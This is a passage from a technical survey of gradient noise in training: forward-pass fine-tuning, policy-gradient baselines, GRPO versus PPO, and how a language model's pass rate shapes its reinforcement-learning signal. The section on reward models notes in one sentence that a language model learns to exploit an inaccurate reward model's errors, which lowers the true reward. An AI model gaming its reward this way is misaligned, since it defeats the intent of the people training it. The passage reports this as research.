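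By these formulas, weight perturbation should be hopeless for a language model with billions of parameters. But Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, used a version of it successfully on models with up to 66 billion. Their method, MeZO, runs the model twice on the same batch, with its parameters shifted by $+\epsilon z$ and $-\epsilon z$, and estimates the gradient as

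$$\frac{f(\theta+\epsilon z)-f(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z.$$

MeZO needs no more memory than running the model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning needed up to 12 times as much. Instead of storing $z$, MeZO stores the seed of the random number generator and recreates $z$ when needed.

Malladi and colleagues show that with $d$ parameters, the mean squared length of this estimate is $d$ times that of the ordinary batch gradient. The standard one-step bound then requires a learning rate $d$ times smaller. For OPT-13B, an older language model with 13 billion parameters, training would take 13 billion times as many steps. In practice, MeZO ran for 20,000 steps and ordinary fine-tuning for 625, which is a factor of 32. MeZO or one of its variants came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks. (The comparison isn't exact, because ordinary fine-tuning used Adam.)

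The bound is too pessimistic for a loss that is flat in most directions. The actual damage depends on the whole Hessian $H$, not just on the largest curvature. For a Gaussian $z$ with unit variance and no noise from the data, the average damage from a step is $\eta^2/2$ times

$$|G|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)+2\,G^{T}HG\;\le\;L\,|G|^2\,(r+2),\qquad r=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{L},$$

where $L$ is the largest curvature and no direction curves downwards. The ratio $r$ is called the effective rank. If a loss has a billion parameters but curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in all the others, $r$ is 100. The method is then at most about 102 times slower than exact gradient descent, not a billion times. The SNR is still about one in a billion, since it counts harmless noise along flat directions too. Malladi and colleagues prove similar results for noisy batches.

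They assume a low effective rank because measuring it in a large language model would take too much computation. Some of their results support the assumption. Training only a small set of added parameters did not speed up MeZO much, as expected if the total number of parameters matters little. The method also worked only with prompts that made the new task resemble the model's original training. *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024) restricts the perturbation of each weight matrix to a low-rank form and reports better results than MeZO on five of six tasks, at both 30 and 66 billion parameters. This is indirect evidence, because a low-rank gradient matrix is not the same as a loss with few curved directions.

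*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) takes fewer steps and tries many more random directions in each. It also estimates the curvature along each direction and gives less weight to sharply curved ones. With this method, OPT-13B reached 94.5% accuracy in 70 steps at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 91.4% with MeZO and 92.0% with backpropagation. Each step used 160 directions and 128 examples, so the run took about 179,000 forward passes on 16 examples each. Most of this work can run in parallel.

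Every update is a combination of the directions tried, so training changed the 13 billion parameters along only 11,200 random directions. This can work only if very many different parameter settings solve the task.

Backpropagation still did much better on a task about word meanings, with 70.1% against 61.9%, even though Chaubard and colleagues did not retune it for large batches. They also report that about 256 directions give an "SNR" of 1 on Qwen3-8B, a newer language model. That SNR is for a single number, the average of the measured slopes, while the SNR of the whole gradient estimate would be about 256 divided by 8 billion.

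### Baselines in ordinary policy gradients

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model normally samples its tokens at random, and backpropagation calculates how each parameter affects their probabilities. As in node perturbation, the noise depends more on how many random choices the model makes than on how many parameters it has.

A baseline matters here for the same reason as in weight perturbation. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one parameter $\theta$ sets the log-odds of the first. The slope of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. With rewards of 101 and 99, the REINFORCE estimate is either 50.5 or −49.5. The true gradient is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 50, so the SNR is 0.0001. Subtracting a baseline of 100 leaves rewards of 1 and −1. The estimate is then 0.5 whichever action the policy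 picks, so its variance is zero.

The baseline does not change the average because probabilities always add up to 1. For any $b$ that doesn't depend on the action,

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]=b\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

In longer tasks, the baseline can depend on the current state. The usual choice is the value function, which is the expected future reward from that state. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this choice as giving almost the lowest possible variance.

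Policy gradient methods have to estimate the value function. GRPO uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. PPO can also replace part of the actual outcome with the critic's predictions from later steps, which is called bootstrapping. This usually reduces the noise further, but errors in the predictions bias the gradient.

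A larger batch reduces noise but not bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express this as the expected cosine of the angle between a batch gradient and the true gradient, which is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the noise scale of the method and $c$ is the cosine between its gradient estimate and the true gradient when the batch is infinite. Suppose PPO has $c$ = 0.8 and $\nu$ = 100, and GRPO has $c$ = 1 and $\nu$ = 1,000. PPO's estimate points closer to the true gradient for batches smaller than 1,500 episodes, and GRPO's points closer for larger batches.

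### Longer episodes

The REINFORCE estimate multiplies an episode's total reward by the sum of $\nabla\log\pi$ over its actions. Each term in the sum averages to zero given what came before, so the terms are uncorrelated and the mean squared length of the sum grows in proportion to the number of actions, $H$. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimate is therefore at most a constant times $H$. If each step can instead give a reward of up to 1, the total can reach $H$, and the upper bound on the variance grows as $H^3$.

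Wei and colleagues use the limit for rewards between 0 and 1 to argue that longer tasks need larger batches. The noise scale also depends on the true gradient, so a gradient that shrinks with $H$ would raise it further. In their control tasks, the true gradient grew with $H$, but the measured noise scale was still higher for longer episodes.

They then compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. The table shows the results with moderate bootstrapping on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (a single swinging rod) and HalfCheetah (a more complex running robot).

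| Actions per episode | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | GRPO ahead from a batch of 4 | GRPO ahead from a batch of 16 |
| 25 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Tied from 16,384 |
| 200 | Tied at 65,536 | PPO ahead even at 65,536 |

GRPO needed larger batches to match the method with a critic when episodes were longer. With the same setting, the two methods tied at 1,024 episodes per batch when training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, and at 2,048 when training a 4-billion-parameter one on long computer tasks. The second result is less certain because it comes from one training run per setting, and 2,048 was the largest batch tested. Once the two methods tied, GRPO needed less computation because it has no critic to train.

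An earlier experiment isolated the effect of delayed credit. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, had a network classify handwritten digits for rewards. Each digit was random, so an answer had no effect on later digits. They artificially gave each answer credit for later rewards too, using a horizon $h$ to set how far ahead the credit extended. The later rewards could only add noise. In theory, the covariance of the gradient is approximately

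$$\Sigma+\Pi\,\Big(h+\frac1h-2\Big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the noise of the task itself and $\Pi$ comes from giving credit to the wrong answers. The second term vanishes at $h=1$ and grows almost linearly for long horizons.

The number of answers needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly linear in $h$. The fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks, and at very short horizons the number sometimes fell as $h$ increased. Hilton and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen training settings caused this. The experiment leaves out the problem of exploration because its actions don't affect later states, unlike in most tasks.

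When actions affect later states, noise can grow much faster than linearly with episode length. Han and Yang calculated the exact variance of REINFORCE for linear systems, in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state plus the effect of random actions. The spectral radius $\rho$ of this matrix indicates whether deviations eventually die out or grow. As episodes grew longer in their examples, the variance stayed bounded when $\rho$ was below 1, grew roughly polynomially at $\rho=1$ and grew exponentially at $\rho=1.118$.

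At a growth factor of 1.118 per step, a deviation grows about 16-fold over 25 steps, and a loss proportional to its square grows about 260-fold. The matrix includes the policy's reactions, so the same machine can have low variance under a policy that stabilizes it and very high variance under one that doesn't.

### More noise near the best policy

A policy often becomes less random as it improves, which can make its gradient noisier. Suppose that an action has a random part $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the reward is $c+g\varepsilon$. The REINFORCE estimate for the average action is

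$$(c+g\varepsilon)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose a policy draws an action $a$ from a Gaussian with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward is $c+g(a-\theta)$. The single-sample estimate of the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is the reward times $(a-\theta)/\sigma^2$. This estimate has mean $g$, the true gradient, and variance $c^2/\sigma^2+2g^2$. With $c=g=1$, the variance divided by the squared true gradient is 3 when $\sigma=1$, 102 when $\sigma=0.1$ and about 10,000 when $\sigma=0.01$. A smaller $\sigma$ makes the actions more alike, which shrinks the differences in reward between them, but the estimate still divides by $\sigma^2$.

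Han and Yang derive this effect for linear systems with a quadratic cost. When the policy's randomness is small compared with the spread of starting states, the noise-to-signal ratio of a one-step task is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the starting states. The best policy in these systems is deterministic, so the ratio can grow without limit as training approaches it. Convergence theorems that require a limit on this ratio, such as those based on strong growth, then no longer apply.

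In one simulation, Han and Yang trained a policy to control the position and speed of an object over 30 steps. Exact gradient descent converged smoothly. SGD and Adam made steady progress at first but oscillated near the best policy, where the noise was high. In another system with quadratic dynamics, the policy was oscillating near the optimum when one inaccurate step made it collapse.

Han and Yang study REINFORCE without a baseline, so their results probably overstate how noisy other methods are. In the example above, a baseline of $c$ removes the $c^2/\sigma^2$ term and leaves a ratio of 2 at any $\sigma$. A state-dependent baseline could also remove much of the variation caused by different starting states.

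### When variance does not decide the outcome

In reinforcement learning, a bad step changes which actions the policy tries next, and so changes the data it learns from, whereas in supervised learning the data stay the same. Two methods with the same average gradient and variance can therefore have very different outcomes.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrate this with three actions whose rewards are always 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy starts out choosing the worst action 88% of the time and the best less than 1% of the time. They used the natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In this problem, it changes the score of the chosen action $a$ by

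$$\eta\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)},$$

and higher scores make actions more likely.

The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance one give equal variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline settled permanently on the second-best action.

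When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just tried. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline pushes the policy to try something else, because most rewards fall below it. Chung and colleagues prove that in this problem, any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best action with certainty. Picking the best action then raises its score, and picking any other action lowers that action's score, so the best action becomes more likely in either case. The minimum-variance baseline can fail to find the best action, even though it has less noise.

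Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was in the furthest room. They calculated the exact value of every action, so estimation errors played no part. Low baselines made the policy deterministic sooner and often left it stuck on a poor route. With the lowest baseline, the policy reached no goal. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more reward but did not fully converge to the best route.

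Mei and colleagues (2023) show in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that a value baseline can be essential for reaching the best action even when it doesn't bound the variance. The natural policy gradient divides by the probability of the chosen action, so its variance grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, with or without the baseline. Without the baseline, the method can settle permanently on a bad action, but adding it and using suitable learning rates ensures that the method finds the best action with probability 1. The expected shortfall in reward after $t$ steps then shrinks as $1/t$.

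The difference is how quickly the policy stops trying alternatives. Suppose bad luck makes it pick the same mediocre action many times in a row. Without a baseline, each pick raises the action's score by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of trying anything else falls exponentially. If that probability starts at 1/2 and halves with each pick, there is a 29% chance that the policy never tries another action. With the value baseline, the increases shrink because the expected reward approaches the reward of the action the policy keeps choosing. The probability of trying something else then falls no faster than $1/t$. If it is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of never trying another action in $T$ steps is $1/(T+1)$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows.

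A policy can still take a very long time to leave a suboptimal action. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, Mei and colleagues started the policy with an 88% probability on the second-best action, which was worth 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the best. The policy took about 8 million steps to leave that action. The theory also assumes that the learner knows the exact value function.

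These failures are most severe with the natural policy gradient. In a problem with two actions, the ordinary policy gradient has bounded variance, and Chung and colleagues prove that it converges to the better action. In experiments, however, it could remain stuck for a long time if the baseline was too low.

Chung and colleagues also prove that the natural policy gradient converges with any bounded baseline if a separate rule chooses which actions to try and keeps the probability of each one high enough. The learner reweights the results to correct for the different sampling. Sampling this way can increase the variance when the learner's policy still spreads its probability across actions, but greatly reduces it when the policy is nearly deterministic and at risk of getting stuck.

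## How does a language model's success rate affect its reinforcement learning signal?

A language model learns very little from a problem that it almost always fails or almost always solves, because its attempts earn nearly identical rewards. When each attempt is marked right or wrong, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for a single problem tends to be highest if the model solves it about half the time. Several training methods therefore favour problems of medium difficulty, and one of them cut training time to about a third. But in 2026, methods that gave more weight to hard problems sometimes produced better models.

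### Attempts compared within a group

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known answers. The model usually attempts each problem 8 to 64 times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. As before, an attempt's weight in the policy gradient is its reward minus a baseline.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) weights each attempt by its reward minus a baseline, which is the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. GRPO uses the whole group's average as the baseline, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes how GRPO also clips large changes in probability, as PPO does. If two attempts out of eight are right, RLOO gives each right attempt a weight of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each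 wrong one 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. GRPO gives them weights of 1.73 and −0.58.

Leaving an attempt's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient correct on average. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that including it multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$, or 7/8 here. The noise shrinks by the same factor, so the SNR doesn't change. Groups don't need to be very large for the baseline to work well. In simulations for *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the gradient error with eight attempts was close to the error with an ideal baseline.

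If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero. At a pass rate of $p$, the chance of this is $p^8+(1-p)^8$, which is 92% at a pass rate of 1%, 43% at 10% and 0.8% at 50%.

### A model with two possible answers

The simplest case is a model that can give only one right answer and one wrong answer, with a single parameter $\theta$ that sets the log-odds of the right one. The slope of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. With $p$ as the baseline, the gradient estimate is

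$$(1-p)(1-p)=(1-p)^2\ \text{ if right},\qquad (0-p)(-p)=p^2\ \text{ if wrong}.$$

The first value occurs with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so the average is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$. The two values differ by $1-2p$, which makes the variance $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$. The SNR of one attempt is therefore

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{p^2(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)(1-2p)^2}=\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-2p)^2}.$$

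At a pass rate of 1%, a right answer raises $\theta$ by 0.98 times the learning rate, and a wrong answer raises it by 0.0001 times the learning rate. Nearly all the learning therefore comes from the one attempt in a hundred that succeeds, and the SNR is about 0.010. At a pass rate of 10%, the SNR is 0.14. At 50%, right and wrong answers both raise $\theta$ by 0.25 times the learning rate. The update is then the same whatever the outcome, as in the earlier example with two equally likely actions, so the SNR grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 50%.

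Real models never reach this extreme because they can be right or wrong in many different ways. Two correct solutions to the same problem may use different words or different methods, and each pushes the parameters in its own direction. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average gradient of the log-probability for right attempts and for wrong ones. Let $s^2$ be the variance of that gradient among attempts with the same reward, and suppose it is the same for both rewards. The true gradient is then $p(1-p)\Delta$, and the SNR becomes

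$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{p(1-p)\,|\Delta|^2}{(1-2p)^2|\Delta|^2+s^2}.$$

Fan and colleagues derive a similar formula for GRPO. When the SNR is low, most of the noise comes from variation among attempts with the same reward. In the last column of the table, $s^2$ is 100 times the squared length of $\Delta$.

| Pass rate | Chance that eight attempts are all right or all wrong | SNR with two possible answers | SNR with varied answers |
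|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.14 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.8% | No upper limit | 0.0025 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.14 | 0.0009 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

With varied answers, the SNR is highest at a 50% pass rate, but any pass rate between 20% and 80% gives at least 60% of that maximum, so aiming for exactly 50% gains little.

The noise also depends on the baseline. In the two-answer model, a baseline of $1-p$ removes all the noise at every pass rate, because both outcomes then give the same gradient estimate, $p(1-p)$. This works only because the model has a single parameter. When variation among answers dominates, the noise for a baseline $b$ is proportional to $p(1-b)^2+(1-p)b^2$, which is smallest at $b=p$.

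Uniform groups give no gradient, but in the two-answer model this loses little signal on a hard problem. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids these zero gradients by taking the baseline from outside the current group. By its simplified formula, uniform groups multiply GRPO's variance by one over the chance of a mixed group, which is about 13 for eight attempts at a pass rate of 1%. The two-answer model doesn't support so large a penalty for RLOO, which has an SNR of 0.0822 in the same case, compared with 0.0825 for $p$ as a fixed baseline. Nearly all of the true gradient on a problem this hard comes from rare successes, so a group of failures contributes little under either baseline.

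### Selecting problems of medium difficulty

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, prove a limit that applies to any network. If RLOO uses $N\ge3$ attempts and the pass rate is below 25% or above 75%, then

$$\mathrm{SNR}\le 4N\,p(1-p).$$

Their proof splits the noise into a part that comes from the number of right answers in the group and a part that comes from differences between answers with the same reward. They calculate the first part exactly and drop the second, so the true SNR can be lower than the calculated value but not higher. For a model with only two possible answers, the second part is zero and the calculated SNR is exact.

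This upper limit proves that problems with extreme pass rates give a poor signal, but a problem with a pass rate of 50% can also have a low SNR if its answers vary a lot. On the project's web page, Zhang, Arora and colleagues also consider the compute needed to generate the answers, which is proportional to $N$. When $p$ is near zero, the SNR is at most about $Np$, so the useful signal per attempt is at most about $p$.

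Very hard problems are common. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from DAPO-17k, a set of mathematics questions, and had two models attempt each one 50 times. The model with 1.5 billion parameters failed all 50 attempts on 34% of the problems, and the model with 7 billion did so on 26%.

The SPEED method first has the model attempt each problem a few times, for example four. It drops the problem if all four answers are right or all four are wrong, and otherwise has the model make 20 more attempts. A problem with a pass rate of 1% is kept 4% of the time, compared with 34% at a pass rate of 10% and 88% at 50%. Generating answers took about twice as long as updating the model, so dropping problems early saves a lot of time.

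Zhang and colleagues measured how long training took to reach set accuracy targets on mathematics tests. SPEED was 3.3 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 1.1 to 6.1 times. In one case, the smaller model reached 30% accuracy on new problems after 7.6 hours instead of 25.9. Some of the comparisons were with DAPO, which discards uniform groups only after generating every answer. SPEED was about three times faster than DAPO, so avoiding wasted attempts probably explains much of the gain.

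In September 2025, however, Zhang and colleagues added a note to the preprint warning that they were investigating an unspecified issue in it and that its results and conclusions might change. Readers can check the theorem by hand, but the speed-ups need independent confirmation.

Selection also changes how much each problem counts in training. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, using four screening attempts followed by 20 more multiplies a problem's average gradient by about 0.17 when its pass rate is close to zero and by 0.88 when it is 50%. They prove that solving every problem is still optimal, but if the model can't solve them all, training will give less weight to the hard ones.

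Other methods use the same idea in different ways:

- *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives, under a simplified model of the answers, that GRPO's gradient for a problem is longest at a pass rate of 50%.
- *DARE* (2026) samples medium-difficulty problems most often but keeps some easy and hard ones, so that the model is less likely to forget easy skills and continues to see hard problems.
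- *ThinkPrior* (2026) estimates difficulty from outside information before the model has made any attempts.
- Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, have the model rewrite its own training problems and keep the versions with the highest $p(1-p)$, which they call learnability. Faulty problems tend to drop out because the model rarely gets the listed answer.

### When rewards barely vary

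The same difficulty arises with rewards that are not simply right or wrong. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the length of the true gradient for one input is at most

$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma_R^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures the network's sensitivity to its parameters and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. If nearly all the outputs earn the same reward, the gradient almost vanishes, even when that reward is very poor. For right-or-wrong rewards, $\sigma_R$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The limit is loose in the two-answer model: between pass rates of 50% and 1%, it falls about threefold, while the true gradient falls 25-fold.

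This theorem concerns the signal, not the noise, so a larger batch doesn't help. Adam doesn't solve the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves each input's share unchanged. Three of the seven text datasets that Razin and colleagues examined had many inputs with almost no variation in reward and plenty of room for improvement. Reinforcement learning had little effect on these inputs, and higher learning rates and more random outputs weren't enough to fix this.

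A short period of supervised training worked better. In the two-answer model, the supervised gradient is $1-p$, which is largest when the model is nearly always wrong. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward that it reached after supervised training on all of them.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) extends the argument to reward models, networks trained to score answers as people would. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly, which is the usual test of its quality, and still give nearly equal scores to all the likely answers, so the reward variance is low. Razin et al. prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises the minimum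 time tenfold, even with exact gradients.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One of their reward models ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together, with a variance of 0.111. The five others had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 but ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model improved the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy. These correlations are imprecise because they come from so few reward models.

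High reward variance doesn't help if the reward model rewards the wrong outputs. In another test, the least accurate public reward model had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in its own score, but not the largest gain in the true reward. With longer training, inaccurate reward models can make the true reward fall, because the language model learns to exploit their errors.

### Room to finish an answer

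A model can also fail a problem because it runs out of space. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define the relative budget as

$$\xi=\frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

where $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an attempt and $T$ is the number that the model needs to reach its first correct solution. If the average $T$ is 2,000, a limit of 1,000 tokens gives $\xi=0.5$ and a limit of 4,000 gives $\xi=2$.

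The theory has three regimes. When $\xi$ is far below 1, successes are rare and the number of attempts needed for a reliable improvement grows without limit. When $\xi$ is around 1, learning is most efficient. When $\xi$ is large, nearly every attempt succeeds, so the possible improvement per update shrinks as $1/\xi$ while the number of attempts needed rises at least in proportion to $\xi$. Training shortens the solutions, which moves problems from the second regime to the third.

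Wachi and colleagues tested three small models on two sets of mathematics problems. For Llama-3.2-3B on school-level questions, the variance of the reward was negligible below $\xi=0.8$ and highest between about 1.5 and 1.8. When they then trained models with GRPO at different token limits, accuracy rose sharply near $\xi=1$ and levelled off beyond about 1.5. If the accuracy tests used the same token limits as training, part of this rise came from cutting off fewer answers, not from better learning.

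These figures do not carry over directly to right-or-wrong rewards. In the theory, earlier solutions earn larger rewards, so rewards still differ between attempts when almost all of them succeed. With a right-or-wrong reward, the variance peaks at a pass rate of 50%, where the token limit equals the median solution length. Wachi and colleagues use a gamma distribution for their detailed calculations, and its median is always below its mean, so the peak would be at $\xi$ below 1. They leave the right-or-wrong case as an open problem. The theory also doesn't cover problems that the model can't solve at all.

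### Do medium-difficulty problems teach the most?

A problem's SNR indicates how reliably the model can currently learn to improve on that problem from a few attempts. It doesn't measure how much that improvement helps on other problems, or how long the problem will remain useful. The model may soon reach a 95% pass rate on a problem it now solves half the time, but it can keep learning for much longer from one it now solves 5% of the time.

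Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained several models with GRPO on small selections of problems. Training on the hardest 10%, which the starting model failed most often, produced gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy problems. They explain that the model kept getting a mixture of right and wrong answers on the hard problems throughout training, but soon solved the easy ones every time.

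Problems can still be too hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports larger improvements from training on problems the model solved at least once in a limited number of attempts than from training on those it never solved. The combination of problems may also matter. In *Beyond Variance* (2026), training on one easy and one hard problem worked better than training on the two problems whose results had varied most, but that comparison also changed the training method to give rare outcomes more weight. When both pairs used the new method, the easy-and-hard pair was still more reliable than the hard problem paired with a high-variance one.

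*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a more thorough test and introduces a method called MaxRL. It shares an author, Andrea Zanette, with SPEED-RL. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average pass rate $p$, while maximum likelihood, the usual objective of supervised learning, maximizes the average of $\log p$. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so hard problems, which have a small $p$, count for much more. MaxRL approximates this by dividing each group's gradient by the group's average reward, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

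The table shows the weight that each method gives to the gradient of a problem's pass rate, relative to a problem with a 50% pass rate. The GRPO figures are for large groups.

| Pass rate | Average pass rate (RLOO) | Medium-difficulty weighting, $p(1-p)$ | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.04 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 50 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 5 |
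| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A fixed weight scales a problem's signal and noise equally, so it can't improve that problem's signal-to-noise ratio. If MaxRL does better, it is probably because it gives hard problems a larger share of each update, despite their noise.

MaxRL did better than medium-difficulty weighting in every setting the researchers tried. In one test, they used only reward to train an image classifier from random weights, so it was almost always wrong at first. Ordinary policy gradients and medium-difficulty weighting made almost no progress, while MaxRL with enough attempts came close to supervised training. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on about 50,000 math problems. The model trained with medium-difficulty weighting needed 12.6 to 29 times as many attempts as the MaxRL model to have the same chance of solving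 a test problem at least once.

That measure favours a method that preserves rare solutions. When scored on a single attempt, MaxRL only matched or modestly beat GRPO on the large models. It was also slower on a small model that trained repeatedly on the same school-level questions. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy there after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. The comparison also doesn't refute SPEED, whose main advantage is that it avoids generating most of the attempts at unpromising problems, whereas the medium-difficulty weighting in the comparison used as many attempts as MaxRL.

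A model can also learn from hard problems by making more attempts at each one. At a pass rate of 1%, 8 attempts have an 8% chance of producing at least one right answer, and 128 attempts have a 72% chance. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the computing budget and then levels off, on both easy and hard problem sets.

Selecting problems by pass rate requires measuring the pass rate, which takes many attempts. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, re-examined a report by other researchers that some hard problems are "unlearnable" even though the model occasionally solves them. They trained a model with half a billion parameters five times on 1,023 mathematics problems. The model still learned from the supposedly unlearnable problems, but slowly. Its average reward on them rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, compared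 with 0.112 on those labelled learnable.

The original explanation was that right answers to the unlearnable problems produce gradients that have little in common. When Chakma and colleagues used equal numbers of right answers, the gradients of easy problems were 1.5 times as similar to one another as those of hard problems. The ratio had been 2.3 before this change, but sampling noise caused only part of the difference between easy and hard problems. Hard problems have fewer right answers to average over, so their gradients are noisier and look less alike.

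The difficulty labels were also unreliable. Chakma and colleagues counted a problem as hard if its pass rate was at most 10%. They made two independent lists of hard problems using 8 to 16 attempts per problem, and only 63–73% of the problems on either list appeared on both. They estimate that 90% agreement would take about 242 attempts per problem. Of 218 problems that researchers would have discarded because they earned no reward during training, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts. A method such as SPEED can tolerate these errors if it retests each problem every time, but a method that permanently removes problems after a few failures may lose many that the model could have learned from.

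## How much does reinforcement learning learn from each episode?

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model within a few hundred steps, even though a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per episode, however long the episode. Supervised training gets information from every token, so reinforcement learning would be thousands of times slower if speed depended only on the amount of information available. Progress also depends on the SNR, which affects how much of that information a gradient step can use, and on how useful the information is for the task. A pre-trained model may also need very little new information. In one experiment, a 26-byte correction produced most of the improvement on school-level mathematics.

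### Bits from labels and rewards

Suppose a question has one right answer, and the model gives it with probability $p$. A label that reveals this answer carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A reward reveals only whether the model's own attempt was right. A success also identifies the answer, so it carries $-\log_2 p$ bits too, but a failure carries only $-\log_2(1-p)$. The average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

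At a pass rate of 0.1%, a success carries 9.97 bits but happens about once in 1,000 attempts, and each failure carries 0.0014 bits. The average is 0.011 bits per attempt, about 900 times less than the label carries.

| Pass rate | Bits in the label | Average bits in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
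| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

On average, a label carries at least as much information as a reward, because anyone who has the label can mark the attempt. The last row appears to show the opposite because its 0.15 bits is the information in a label that confirms the expected answer. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the label will be something else 10% of the time. Those labels carry much more information, which brings the average to at least 0.47 bits.

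The first row shows why reinforcement learning is a poor way to learn a language from scratch. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens guesses the next token correctly about once in 100,000 attempts. Raising its pass rate to 10% takes four tenfold improvements, and for most of that time the reward carries only a small fraction of a bit per attempt. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, gives it the correct token at every position.

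### Bits per unit of computation

Long episodes make the comparison worse for reinforcement learning, because a model may generate thousands of tokens before it gets a reward. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. Once a model has learned how common each token is, this falls to about 11 bits, and for most of pre-training it is around 3. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem gets at most one bit from the reward, or 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the limit is a millionth of a bit per token.

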